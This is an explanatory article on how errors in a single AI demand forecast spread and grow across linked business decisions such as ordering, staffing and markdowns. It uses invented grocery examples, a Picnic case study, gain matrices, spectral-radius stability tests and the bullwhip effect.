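# Error amplification when one AI model's output drives several linked operational decisions

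## How one model's error reaches many decisions

Error amplification is the growth of a mistake as it passes from one decision to the next. It has become a practical concern because many organisations now feed the output of one AI model, such as a demand forecast or a risk score, into several automated decisions at once. The AI model is the upstream model, and each decision process that uses its output is a downstream function. An error in the upstream model reaches every downstream function. Because these functions also affect one another, the eventual damage can be larger than the original error and can appear in a part of the business that seems unrelated to forecasting.

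Suppose a grocery chain uses an AI model to forecast demand, and the forecast sets store orders, warehouse staffing, delivery schedules and markdowns (price cuts to clear ageing stock). Customers buy 100,000 cases of goods every week, but one week the forecast is 110,000, which is 10% too high. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out delivery delays for now.

The stores aim to hold two weeks of stock, so the ordering software tops them up to twice the weekly forecast. In a normal week, the stores have 100,000 cases left and a target of 200,000, so they order 100,000. When the forecast is 10% too high, the target rises to 220,000 and the order to 120,000. Even though the software is working as designed, a 10% error in the forecast becomes a 20% error in the order.

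The grocer sets the warehouse rota directly from the forecast. If one worker can move 1,000 cases a week, the grocer rosters 110 people when 100 would normally be enough. The warehouse is still short-handed in the first week, because the stores have ordered 120,000 cases and 110 people can move only 110,000. The manager pays overtime to get the rest out. If the forecast is still high in the second week, the rota again provides 110 people, but the stores already hold their extra stock and go back to ordering 100,000 cases, so ten workers are idle. The grocer also books delivery runs from the forecast, so it has too few lorries in the first week and too many in the second.

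The forecast error delays the markdowns that should clear the surplus. If the goods keep for two weeks, customers will buy 200,000 of the 220,000 cases in that time, and the other 20,000 will spoil unless the price comes down. But the pricing software estimates future sales from the same forecast, and at 110,000 cases a week all the stock would sell in exactly two weeks. Prices therefore stay where they are until the goods are close to their date, when only a deep cut will sell what is left.

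Retailers have a decent reason to base several decisions on one model. They order stock by item and day, plan promotions by item and week, and agree terms with suppliers for a year, and all of these depend on the same underlying demand. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) argue in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* that separate models disagree, so the retailer loses money at each hand-off, through stock, markdowns or lost sales. Summing a single forecast for each item in each store gives plans that add up by construction, but they all share that forecast's mistakes.

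### Fan-out, chain and loop

Fan-out means that one output has many users. The rota and the lorry bookings went wrong in the same week because both were based on the number 110,000. This is a common-cause error, which reaches several functions because they share a source. Ordinarily, one function can make up for a failure in another, as when a well-stocked store keeps selling despite a late delivery. A common-cause error removes that protection. Amazon's *Data Scientist, Demand Forecasting*, a job advertisement, tells applicants that their models will influence hundreds of millions of dollars of automated inventory decisions every week, labour plans for tens of thousands of employees, and the company's financial outlook. The advertisement is good evidence of how many decisions depend on the forecasts, but it doesn't show how often they go wrong.

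In a chain, each function feeds the next. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical manufacturer that runs its supply chain with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks on their own. The forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K", and the procurement agent places rush orders for materials. The production agent receives the inflated forecast and confirmation that the materials are coming, so it reorganises the factory around them. The confirmation seems to support the forecast, but it is only a result of the same error. Finally, the logistics agent books lorries and warehouse space. A simple range check would stop this tenfold error, but a 10% error would pass most range checks.

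In a loop, an action changes the data that the model later receives. The classic case predates modern AI. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses an airline that estimates high-fare demand from past high-fare sales, then uses the estimate to decide how many seats to hold back for high-fare passengers. If the estimate is too low, the airline holds back too few seats and sells more cheap ones. Some passengers who would have paid the high fare buy the cheap ticket, so recorded high-fare sales fall and the next estimate is lower still.

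*When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) describes a forecast that predicts a shortage at grocery stores. The stores restock early, the shortage never comes, and recorded sales stay flat. The sales record alone cannot show whether demand was steady or early restocking absorbed a surge. A model retrained on that record learns the effect of the grocer's own action as if it were a fact about customers. Xie and colleagues argue that this distortion grows with each round of retraining, but they are proposing a research agenda and have not measured the growth. The same mechanism appears in the running example, where a deep markdown sells off the surplus and the extra sales enter the record, which can keep the next forecast high.

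### Random error, bias and distribution shift

Every forecast misses by something. For the functions downstream, a great deal depends on whether the misses fall on both sides or always on the same one. Imagine 100 stores of equal size whose forecasts each miss by about 10%, some high and some low, independently of one another. In the total for the warehouse most of the misses cancel, and the total is typically out by about 1%. If every store's forecast is 10% too high, the total is 10% too high. Averaging over weeks works the same way, so random error shrinks in the sum and a lasting bias does not. (The costs of random error need not cancel so neatly. A full shelf on Wednesday does nothing for the customer who found it empty on Tuesday.)

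Sanders and Graman (2009), in *Quantifying costs of forecast errors*, compared the effects of forecast bias and random spread in a simulated warehouse with realistic labour costs. Bias raised costs considerably more than spread did, and high bias combined with high spread was especially damaging. Sanders and Graman (2016), in *Impact of Bias Magnification on Supply Chain Costs*, found the same ranking in a simulated supply chain with a retailer and a supplier. Sharing forecasts between the two firms, a standard remedy, helped much less against high bias than against random error. Neither study involved an AI model, but the ranking probably carries over because bias affects costs in the same way whatever produced the forecast. The size of the effect depends on each firm's costs.

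In the 2009 results, a small deliberate bias in the cheaper direction lowered costs, but overshooting the best amount appeared to do more harm than having no bias at all. This matters more when several functions share a forecast, because the cheaper direction differs between them. A grocer wants the delivery forecast a little high, for fear of losing customers, but the fresh fish forecast a little low, so no single bias suits both.

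Lasting bias often comes from distribution shift, a change since training in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to outcomes. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on supply-chain forecasting, distinguishes changes in the inputs (a rare type of promotion becomes common), in demand itself (tastes change), and in the relation between the two. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, gives a hypothetical example of a changed relation. A retailer's model has learned that a 20% price cut multiplies demand by 2.5, but after a competitor starts running frequent promotions, the same cut multiplies demand by only 1.6. The model now over-predicts demand during every promotion by more than half. It also under-predicts demand in ordinary weeks, so total demand may look stable and an accuracy report on the total may show no problem.

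Shift is dangerous because nothing crashes and, in the words of *DriftGuard*, "dashboards remain green". *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021), a study of practitioners in fields such as cancer detection and landslide detection, reported that the effects of drift could take two to three years to show. A grocer makes sales every day and should find out sooner, provided somebody checks promotions separately.

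### Coupling, gain and lead time

Whether an error grows after it leaves the model depends on the functions that use the output. Functions are coupled when one function's action changes another's inputs or results. Coupling left the warehouse short-handed because the rota matched the forecast, but store orders determined the real workload. Coupling can cause losses even when the forecast is sound. In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles and sends the figure to an inventory agent and a pricing agent at once. The inventory agent orders enough consoles to meet the surge at current prices, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. The price rise causes demand to collapse just as the consoles arrive.

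Links between operational decisions are becoming more common. According to *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a vision statement by operations-management researchers and practitioners, AI-driven pricing now interacts tightly with forecasting, replenishment and fulfilment, and some systems also synchronise prices with routing and staffing.

Gain is the size of the change in a function's output divided by the size of the change in its input. The ordering software turned 10,000 extra cases of forecast into 20,000 extra cases of orders, so its gain was 2. The rota turned a 10% rise into a 10% rise, a gain of 1. A function with a gain above 1 amplifies changes in its input. Gain can also vary with the value of the input. The vision statement gives the example of goods that ship in boxes of 24, where forecasts of 63.5 and 65.3 units make little difference because three boxes cover either.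 The gain between those two forecasts is zero. But if the forecast rises from 71 units to 73, the store needs a fourth box, so a change of under 3% raises the order by a third.

Lead time is the delay between a decision and its effect, such as between an order and its delivery. In INFORMS's *Forecasting Personas for Retail* (2025), Debdatta Sinha Roy notes that managers of retail distribution centres must plan labour at least four to six weeks ahead, and earlier before a holiday. An error in that plan therefore takes weeks to show on the warehouse floor. Business functions that keep correcting during the delay can overshoot. This is one source of the bullwhip effect, in which the variability of orders grows from the customer towards the factory.

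### One forecast at Picnic

Picnic, an online grocer whose markets include the Netherlands and Germany, uses one forecast for several linked decisions. A neural network predicts the number of deliveries for each local hub and part of the day, from one to 14 days ahead (Vela, 2026, *The amazing journey of leaving behind your best feature*). Picnic uses the prediction to plan capacity, staffing and routes and to allocate vehicles, and Vela writes that "even small forecast errors ripple through the entire chain". *From Supplier to Doorstep* (Rianne and Kapcak, 2026) adds customer-service staffing to these uses. A separate model forecasts demand for individual products and triggers orders to suppliers, so not every decision depends on the delivery forecast.

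Picnic has experienced abrupt distribution shift. Shopping habits changed suddenly during the Covid pandemic, and Rianne and Kapcak write that the older models could not extrapolate to the new behaviour. The company's forecasts can also create a feedback loop. When a forecast is too low, Picnic plans too little capacity, delivery slots close, and some customers cannot order. The order history then contains only the orders that capacity allowed. Picnic tries to break the loop by first estimating what demand would have been without limits. Even so, Vela reports severe under-forecasting after temporary capacity limits had ended. Few public accounts from operators come closer to showing a past restriction still affecting an AI forecast, but this is an engineer's description, without figures for how often it happened or how much the error grew in staffing and routing.

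Picnic also chose to use one model for both the two-week plan and the updates during the day. Two models would have been more work to maintain and might have given different forecasts for the same demand. To make the updates work, the team gave the model the number of deliveries already booked. Vela credits this input with cutting the next-day error by 20–50% on average, but admits that nobody tested this formally. The drawback was that bad forecasts became hard to explain. When a forecast seven days ahead was wrong, the cause could be the booking data, a misread capacity signal or a holiday. Sometimes the model predicted fewer deliveries than customers had already booked.

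### What tractable oversight requires

Each function in the grocery example would pass an inspection. The ordering software reached its stock target, the rota matched the forecast, and the pricing software followed its rule. A test of the ordering software checks the order it produces from a forecast, but does not include the warehouse. Only someone who compares the 120,000 ordered cases with the 110 rostered workers will notice the gap. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that a collection of safe AI agents may not be safe, and Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* makes the same point about agents that belong to different organisations. Both rely mostly on argument and constructed cases. The grocery example suggests that the problem can arise in ordinary operations.

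Checking only the forecast's accuracy can also mislead. Xie and colleagues observe that in a loop, a low error may mean only that the system pushed events towards the prediction. If the deep markdown lifts sales to 110,000 cases, the forecast of 110,000 will score as accurate.

Oversight of such a system is manageable when people can find the source of an error, predict what an intervention will do, and act before losses pass a set limit. Picnic's engineers struggled to find the source. They could see that the forecast was wrong but could not tell which part of the model had caused the error.

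Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder than it sounds. Suppose the grocer spots the mistake after a week and corrects the forecast to 100,000 cases. The stock target drops back to 200,000, but because the stores still hold 120,000, the next order is 80,000. Although the correction is right, the warehouse's workload falls to a fifth below normal instead of returning to normal. More surprises are likely if other teams use the forecast without having told its owners.

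Whether staff can act on an error in time depends as much on lead times as on how alert they are. The grocer has two weeks before the surplus spoils, but a rota fixed a month ahead will still reflect the error for weeks after someone discovers it. At Picnic, business and operations staff review the delivery forecast and adjust it before the company commits to a plan. Vela notes that checking for anomalous or missing forecasts now takes just one person per market. That person will notice a forecast close to zero, but probably not one that is 10% too high every day.

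## Mapping the dependencies and calculating whether an error grows

A useful map shows every function that uses the upstream model's output, directly or indirectly, and every way those functions affect one another. Drawing it takes four steps, and the order matters: listing the known users of the output, finding the unknown ones, adding the links that run through the outside world, and marking the loops. Assigning a gain to each link then allows a rough calculation of whether an error will die out or grow.

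### Finding every user of the forecast

The first list comes from asking the grocery chain's forecasting team, who can name the ordering software, the warehouse rota, the delivery bookings and the markdown software. For each, the team should write down who owns it, which version of the forecast it uses (next day or next month, one store or the whole chain), how often it receives the forecast, and what it does with the number, which is needed later to calculate the gain.

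The team will probably miss some users of the model's output. Sculley, Holt and colleagues explained why in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), which drew on their experience at Google. Teams often write a model's predictions to files or logs that others can read, and eventually somebody builds a system on them without telling the model's owners. Sculley and colleagues called these systems undeclared consumers. Without barriers, they wrote, "engineers will naturally use the most convenient signal at hand", especially close to a deadline. When the owners change the model, even an improvement can break a system they don't know about. The paper is good evidence that this happens, but it has no counts to show how often.

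To look for undeclared users, the grocer can pull every account that read the forecast in the past year from the access logs and cross off the ones already on the list. A full year is worth checking because a budgeting tool may read the forecast only once, in October. But the logs record only the accounts that read the forecast directly. If an analyst downloads it every Monday and emails a spreadsheet to the regional managers, who use it to hire seasonal staff, only the analyst appears in the logs. Somebody has to ask every reader where the numbers go next, and then ask those people the same thing.

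Permissions catch some of what the logs miss. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions or strict service agreements between a model's owners and its users. The grocer could close general access to the forecast and reopen it only for teams that register a use. Users whom nobody could trace will then come forward, because their software has stopped working. (It is kinder to announce the date and close access for one hour on a Tuesday morning than to do it for good on a Friday night.)

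Some dependencies are hidden in corrections to another model's output. Suppose the grocer's forecast runs 10% high and the rota team has learned to divide it by 1.1. If somebody later fixes the forecast but the team keeps dividing, the warehouse will be 9% short of staff. Sculley and colleagues call a series of such adjustments a correction cascade, in which one model learns a small correction to another, a third model corrects the second, and so on. The cascade can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse. They suggest building the correction into the original model or building a separate one. Until that happens, each correction belongs on the map as a separate function.

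Programmers have long had tools that trace dependencies between pieces of code. In 2015 such tools were much rarer for data, although Sculley and colleagues pointed to one system in which engineers labelled every data source so that automated checks could resolve the full tree of dependencies. Little published evidence shows how many organisations do this today.

The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators recommend assessing risk for each model and in aggregate, where aggregate risk includes dependencies among models and their reliance on the same data, assumptions or methods. They describe an inventory of models as common industry practice and expect a good one to hold enough information to understand both kinds of risk. They do not specify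 what a record of dependencies should contain, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from the guidance.

The definition of a model is a bigger drawback for anyone tracing how errors spread. The regulators leave out simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, and they exclude generative and agentic AI altogether. A grocer who copied this standard would list the forecast but not the rota, which is calculated by dividing the forecast by 1,000. The resulting map would not show why the warehouse was short-handed.

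### Links through the outside world

Two systems can affect each other through customers' behavior, and access logs don't record that link. Sculley and colleagues call this a hidden feedback loop and give the example of a web page where one system picks the products and another picks the reviews. Neither system takes data from the other, but when the first picks different products, visitors click on different things, and those clicks can change how the review system behaves. Hidden feedback loops can also connect systems at different companies, such as two investment firms' models that trade in the same market.

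The grocer can look for such links by making two lists. The first covers what each function changes in the world: the ordering software changes the stock on the shelves, the markdown software changes prices, and the rota changes how fast goods leave the warehouse. The second covers what each function or data set measures. There may be a link wherever something in the first list affects something in the second. Prices affect sales, and the forecast learns from the sales record. A slow warehouse leaves shelves empty, and the resulting drop in sales looks like low demand in the sales record.

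Song and Cai (2027) automate a similar search in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*. They study language-model agents that coordinate separate modules, such as payment and fulfilment in a shop. Their method matches actions in one module with later responses in another, then checks that the direction and delay are consistent across repeated runs.

They also prove how many trials are enough to find every true link with a chosen probability, assuming that the trials are independent. The number depends on how often the first module acts and how often the response is detectable. Suppose there are ten links, the first module acts in half the trials, and the response is visible one time in five. Then 53 trials per link give at least a 95% chance of finding all ten. A grocer who gets one trial a week would need about a year. No number of trials will reveal a link whose source never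 acts, which is a problem for links that matter only in a crisis. The proof doesn't cover false links, which coincidences could produce because its rule accepts a link after a single match.

The last step is to mark the loops by following the arrows from each function and noting every route that leads back to it. Each loop also needs a rough estimate of how long one trip round it takes. Slow loops are the easiest to overlook. Sculley and colleagues warn that feedback is harder to detect when it builds up gradually, as it may when a team seldom updates its models.

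### When part of the map belongs to someone else

All this assumes that somebody can question every owner, but the grocer often buys the forecast, or the data behind it, from another firm. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) maps networks of organisations that provide models and data to one another in the same way. A developer usually knows which components feed directly into its own, sometimes knows what feeds into those, and knows little beyond that. If two suppliers share a data source without the buyer's knowledge, the buyer's model may be overconfident on the shared data, and the buyer has no reason to check. A loop can also be too long for any one organisation to see all of it, as when a language model's customers publish text that the model's developer later collects for training.

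Hopkins and colleagues examined one kind of loss along such chains in detail. Suppose an employer must explain why its hiring software rejected an applicant, and the software relies on other firms' models to process the application. The employer cannot probe those models freely, so it combines an explanation of its own model with its suppliers' explanations of theirs. Each explanation is a set of gains, which estimate how much a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. The employer combines the explanations by multiplying these gains along the chain.

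Each of these estimates contains some error. Hopkins and colleagues prove that in a straight chain, the expected squared error of the combined explanation has an upper bound that can grow exponentially with the chain's length. At each step, the bound multiplies the inherited error by a constant and adds some new error. In simulations with small neural networks, they also compared the combined explanations with ones computed from full access to the whole chain. The two sets pointed in increasingly different directions as the chains got longer and as each model got more suppliers. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would have had to change more to get a different decision than one who followed the full-access explanation. The data were synthetic, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to a real business, but anyone who multiplies estimated gains along a long chain also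 compounds the errors in the estimates. Measuring the effect from one end of the chain to the other, where possible, is a valuable check.

Their second case study concerns choices that a buyer can undo only by accepting a worse result. They trained image classifiers on bird photographs under various fairness constraints, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) under other constraints, producing more than 10,000 models. The fine-tuned models did not have to inherit the original constraint, but the stronger it had been, the worse the available trade-off between accuracy and fairness became. The original constraint also mattered more than the one applied during fine-tuning. A supplier's design choice can therefore limit a downstream function without passing on any error, and a map of gains will not show that limit.

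### From the map to a matrix of gains

Each arrow on the map needs a gain. For a simple rule, someone can read the gain off the code. For everything else, a gain estimated from historical records can be badly wrong. A heatwave raises both orders and sales of cold drinks, so the records show sales rising with orders, but hardly any of the same drinks would sell if they were ordered in a cold week. Song and Cai prove that when a hidden cause like the heatwave drives both the action and the result, a model that learns only from such records can have an error that no number of additional records will remove. In their simulations, the squared error of this kind of model rose from 0.04 to 16 as they strengthened the hidden cause, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.04.

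One way to measure an error's effect is to run each case twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and compare the results. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Local Errors to System Failures* for teams of language-model agents that answer questions. They split each gain, which measures how much an error grows or shrinks between agents, into two parts: how much of an error in one agent's message gets into the next agent's input, and how much of that survives in the next agent's output. The split would be useful in a business too. For example, if the rota software averages the forecast with last year's sales, a ten-case forecast error becomes a five-case error before the software schedules anybody. Because Yu and colleagues track four kinds of error, including factual mistakes and made-up content, and one kind can turn into another, each of their gains is a small table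 rather than a single number.

The notation is compact. Let x be the list of errors in all the functions, where an error is the difference between what a function does and what it would have done without the original mistake. Let W be the table of gains, with a row for each function that receives an error and a column for each function that passes one on. Let z be the original mistake, and let B record where it enters and how strongly. Then:

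x = Wx + Bz

In words, the error in each function is whatever arrives from the other functions plus whatever part of the original mistake hits it directly. (Yu and colleagues use the same equation but write the first agent's own response as a separate factor.) Subtracting Wx from both sides gives (I − W)x = Bz, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. If I − W has an inverse, then:

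x = (I − W)⁻¹Bz

When errors eventually fade, the inverse of I − W equals the sum I + W + W² + W³ and so on. Each multiplication by W carries an error along one more link, so the sum includes every route by which the error can reach each function. In a system without loops, the sum ends at the longest chain of links. Yu and colleagues rely on this. Some of their agents exchange messages for several rounds, but each turn counts as a new function, which turns the loop into a finite chain. A grocer's loop runs every day for years, so its sum has no last term and may not converge.

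None of this requires the functions to be linear. Yu and colleagues say that language models are not, and treat the gains as approximations fitted to observed changes. They also show that whatever the fit does not explain in one agent spreads along the same routes as the error. A poor estimate near the start of a chain can therefore make the predictions for everything after it inaccurate.

### The grocery loop in numbers

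The two-week stock rule described earlier had a gain of 2 for only one week. Calculating the effect of a lasting error requires gains that persist, so this example uses invented figures for bread, which the stores cannot keep overnight. The ordering software orders 1.2 cases for each case in the forecast. For each extra case ordered, staff put half a case on the markdown shelf and give the rest away. Customers buy 0.8 of each extra case on that shelf, and the tills record the sale. The forecast changes by one case for each one-case change in recorded sales.

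These four gains fill the matrix W:

| Error arriving in | from forecast | from orders | from markdowns | from recorded sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Orders | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Markdowns | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded sales | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

If a fault in the model adds 10 cases to every forecast, orders rise by 12 cases, markdowns by 6 and recorded sales by 4.8. The next forecast is then 14.8 cases too high: 10 from the fault, which persists, and 4.8 from the sales record. The loop gain is 1.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.48. The forecast error rises to 17.1 cases in the third round and settles at 10/(1 − 0.48), or about 19.2, so the loop multiplies the lasting error by 1.92. Orders end up 23 cases too high. A bakery rota that uses the forecast is outside the loop, but it is still based on a forecast that is 19.2 cases too high.

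The grocer then sets a larger ordering margin because the bread shelves keep running empty. If the other three gains stay the same, the results are as follows.

| Ordering gain | Loop gain | Forecast error in round 3 | Forecast error in round 10 | Error settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.48 | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 24 | 45 | 50 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 30 | 100 | never |
| 3.0 | 1.20 | 36 | 260 | never |

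At an ordering gain of 2.0, the loop multiplies the lasting error by 5, and orders settle 100 cases too high instead of 23. At 2.5, the loop gain is exactly 1, so each trip around the loop brings back the full previous error, the fault adds another ten cases, and the total grows without limit. At 3.0, the error grows faster with every round.

These systems would be hard to tell apart by watching them for a few rounds. In round 3, the error is 17 cases in the safest system and 36 in the worst. Both errors are bad, but neither looks like it is growing out of control.

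The formula gives the level at which errors settle, so the user has to check first that they do. With an ordering gain of 3.0 they never settle, but a spreadsheet still calculates 10/(1 − 1.2) = −50 without a warning. That result looks like a forecast that settles 50 cases too low.

Precision matters more as the loop gain approaches 1. If a grocer estimates that the loop gain is between 0.43 and 0.53, the multiplier is between 1.8 and 2.1, which is precise enough for most purposes. With the same uncertainty around 0.80, from 0.75 to 0.85, the multiplier is between 4 and 6.7.

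### The spectral radius and the small-gain condition

For a single loop, multiplying the gains is enough to tell whether an error grows. When several loops share functions, the test uses the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is a factor by which W scales some pattern of errors while keeping their proportions. If the spectral radius is below 1, every pattern of errors eventually fades, the infinite sum converges, and the solution for x is valid. For the first bread loop, the spectral radius is 0.83, the fourth root of the loop gain of 0.48, because W moves an error along one link at a time and the loop has four links. In a single loop, the spectral radius is below 1 exactly when the loop gain is.

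The same condition appears in Song and Cai's work on modular agents. They consider an agent that predicts the effects of its actions by combining slightly wrong models of the separate modules. A matrix of effects between modules serves as W. They prove that if the spectral radius is below 1, the total effect of these small errors converges to (I − W)⁻¹ times the errors. It grows without limit if some eigenvalue equals 1 or has a size above 1, provided the errors contain at least a trace of the matching pattern. The bread loops with ordering gains of 2.5 and 3.0 are examples of these two unstable cases. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) gives the same boundary for false claims that agents pass to one another over rounds of discussion.

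Song and Cai's theorem is mathematically sound, but their experiments only loosely support it. They simulated chains of one to eight modules and compared a predictor that knew the causal structure with one that did not. The gap in squared error was 3.4 for one module and 4.2 for eight, but it dipped to 3.3 for six. The experiments also varied the length of a chain, which is different from raising a loop's spectral radius above 1.

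They also derive an upper limit on the accumulated error that uses only the eigenvalues. It holds only for what mathematicians call normal matrices, and the matrix of a one-way chain is not normal. For example, if two functions run in sequence with a gain of 10 from the first to the second, both eigenvalues are zero, but an error of one case in the first becomes ten cases in the second. A spectral radius below 1 therefore shows that errors stay finite, but finding their size requires the full calculation of (I − W)⁻¹.

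Control engineers know a more general version as the small-gain condition. In its simplest form, two systems that feed each other are stable if each is stable alone and the product of their gains is below 1. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extends this to more than two systems and to gains that vary with the size of the input. However the errors are spread over the functions, passing them all along one link must leave at least one function with a smaller error than before, so that no set of errors can sustain itself. For constant gains, this amounts to a spectral radius below 1, according to *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009).

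Operations staff may find it easier to discuss a check of this condition that uses error limits instead of eigenvalues. Each function in the bread loop gets a limit, such as 10 cases for the forecast, 21 for orders, 11 for markdowns and 9 for recorded sales. With an ordering gain of 2.0, a forecast error at its limit produces an order error of 20. Orders at their limit produce a markdown error of 10.5, markdowns at their limit produce a sales error of 8.8, and sales at their limit produce a forecast error of 9. Every result is below the limit for that function, which proves that the spectral radius is below 1. With an ordering gain of 2.5, no set of four limits passes this test.

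The small-gain condition is conservative because it uses the size of each gain and ignores the sign, so a system can fail it and still be stable. Some links counteract errors. Suppose the bakery buyers cut their orders when the markdown shelf is full, and this changes the loop gain from 0.48 to −0.48. A lasting error then shrinks to about two thirds of its original size, but the small-gain condition gives the same result for both loops. (The gains that Yu and colleagues fit are never negative, so their model cannot represent errors that cancel either.) Correction can also be too strong, as with a loop gain of −2, where each trip around the loop reverses the previous error and doubles it.

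### Where the calculation goes wrong

Errors can accumulate even when nothing amplifies them. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) had copies of a small language model update a record 12 times according to fixed rules, and ran each of three layouts 100 times. In the chain, each agent handed its result to the next. In the star, four agents proposed an update at every step and a judge combined their proposals. In the mesh, agents also criticised one another's proposals before a vote. The chain had the largest total error, about 2,094, against 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star, even though it should have been the most stable judging by its spectral radius.

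Parks and Alharthi attribute this to the small error that every agent adds. The star and the mesh average these errors out at each step, while the chain passes them on. They acknowledge that this is a case study, with one model and three layouts, and their matrix shows which agents communicate but doesn't measure any gains. But simple arithmetic supports their explanation. If 12 functions in a row each have a gain of 1 and each add an error of one case in the same direction, the last is off by 12 cases, even though the chain's spectral radius is zero. The practical fix is to include in Bz the errors that begin in the downstream functions as well as the upstream model's.

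Thresholds cause a different problem because they make the gain depend on the size of the error, as the boxes of 24 did. If staff mark bread down only when more than 50 cases are left at six o'clock, someone who tests the system with a ten-case error may miss the loop. It is safer to calculate the gains for several error sizes, up to the largest that the range checks would let through.

Capacity limits eventually stop any real error from growing. Bread orders stop rising when the lorries are full or the bakery runs out of flour. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a similar pattern among language-model agents, in which an error spreads at first if the rate at which agents adopt it, multiplied by the network's spectral radius, exceeds the rate at which they recover. The spread then levels off, and does so quickly in networks with many links or a central hub. The linear calculation describes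 only the early stage, so it cannot estimate the final damage, but it is still worth doing because that is when stopping the error is cheapest. Even after the lorries are full, the error affects the grocer's other goods. The surplus bread takes their place, so they sell out and their recorded sales fall.

Gains also change when customers' behavior changes. At an ordering gain of 2.0, the bread loop is stable because customers buy only 0.8 of each extra case on the markdown shelf. If regular customers learn to come in the evening and buy all of it, the gain at that step rises to 1 and the loop gain rises from 0.8 to 1.0, even though the software hasn't changed. A shift can also lower this gain, as the weakened price cut in Katz's example would. A distribution shift can therefore both cause a forecast error and change how strongly the system amplifies it, so gains measured before the shift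 may be wrong just when the grocer needs them.

A missing link can reverse the result. The safest bread loop, with its loop gain of 0.48, can become part of an unstable system if the chain also uses software that gives more shelf space to products with higher forecasts. Products with more space sell more. If each extra case in the forecast adds 0.6 of a case to recorded sales this way, the shelf-space loop is stable by itself, with a multiplier of 2.5. But both loops pass through the forecast, so their gains add up to 1.08, and together they are unstable. The bakery team and the shelf-space team could each test their own loop and correctly find it safe. If both loops take the same time to go round, orders will be 39 cases above normal by the third round, while a map without the shelf-space software would predict 21. A gap that large between actual and predicted orders is a good reason to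 check the map for a missing link.

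## How delays and repeated corrections make errors grow

The bread forecast went wrong because its own errors fed back into it through the sales record. Errors can also grow without such a loop if a decision takes weeks to have an effect and the software keeps revising it in the meantime. Supply-chain researchers have studied this growth, later named the bullwhip effect, since the 1950s, and engineers who design cruise control for cars have studied a similar effect. Hardly any of their evidence involves AI, but much of it applies however the numbers were produced, because the growth comes from delays and from how strongly a function reacts to new numbers.

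### The order-up-to rule

Many retailers reorder stock with an order-up-to rule. At the end of each week, the ordering software forecasts weekly demand and multiplies it by L, the number of weeks the stock has to last, to set a target. It then adds the stock on hand to the goods already on order, subtracts anything the store still owes to customers, and orders enough to bring the total up to the target. L is the lead time in weeks plus one, because the stock must also last until the next chance to order. If delivery takes one full week, L is 2.

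Suppose the grocer sells 100 cases of tinned tomatoes a week, L is 2, and the forecast is the average of the last five weeks' sales. In week 1, customers happen to buy 150 cases, and then sales go back to 100.

| Week | Customers buy | Forecast | Target | Stock and goods on order | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 110 | 220 | 50 | 170 |
| 2 to 5 (each week) | 100 | 110 | 220 | 120 | 100 |
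| 6 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Of the 170 cases ordered in week 1, 150 replace what customers bought. The software orders the other 20 because its forecast rose by 10 cases a week and the stock has to last two weeks. In week 6 the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls back, and the software orders 20 cases fewer than customers bought. Weekly orders range from 80 to 170 cases, while sales range from 100 to 150.

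Each week, the order equals the latest demand plus the change in the target. If the grocer never changed the target, orders would match sales, with no amplification. A longer lead time makes each change in the target bigger. If delivery takes five weeks instead of one, L is 6, and the same busy week produces an order of 210 followed by one of 40.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how much the rule amplifies, and their chapter *The Bullwhip Effect* sets out the steps. Let p be the number of weeks in the moving average. One extra case of demand raises the average by 1/p and the target by L/p, so the order rises by 1 + L/p. After p weeks, the extra case leaves the average and the order falls by L/p. If each week's demand is independent of every other week's, squaring these two effects and adding them gives the variance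 of orders divided by the variance of demand:

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

For L = 2 and p = 5, the ratio is 2.12. In the tomato example, orders differed from normal by 70 and then by 20, while sales differed by 50, so the ratio is the same, (70² + 20²)/50² = 2.12.

Chen and colleagues present this ratio as a minimum. It is exact when the target is just a multiple of the forecast, as it is here. Many retailers also hold safety stock based on the size of recent forecast errors, and revising that stock adds more variation. The derivation assumes that average demand is constant and that the retailer can return surplus goods for free, so an order can be negative. Chen and colleagues report that simulations without free returns gave much the same results. The assumption that demand is independent from week to week matters more. If busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, the amplification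 is smaller. With a correlation of 0.9 from one week to the next, the minimum falls from 2.12 to 1.46.

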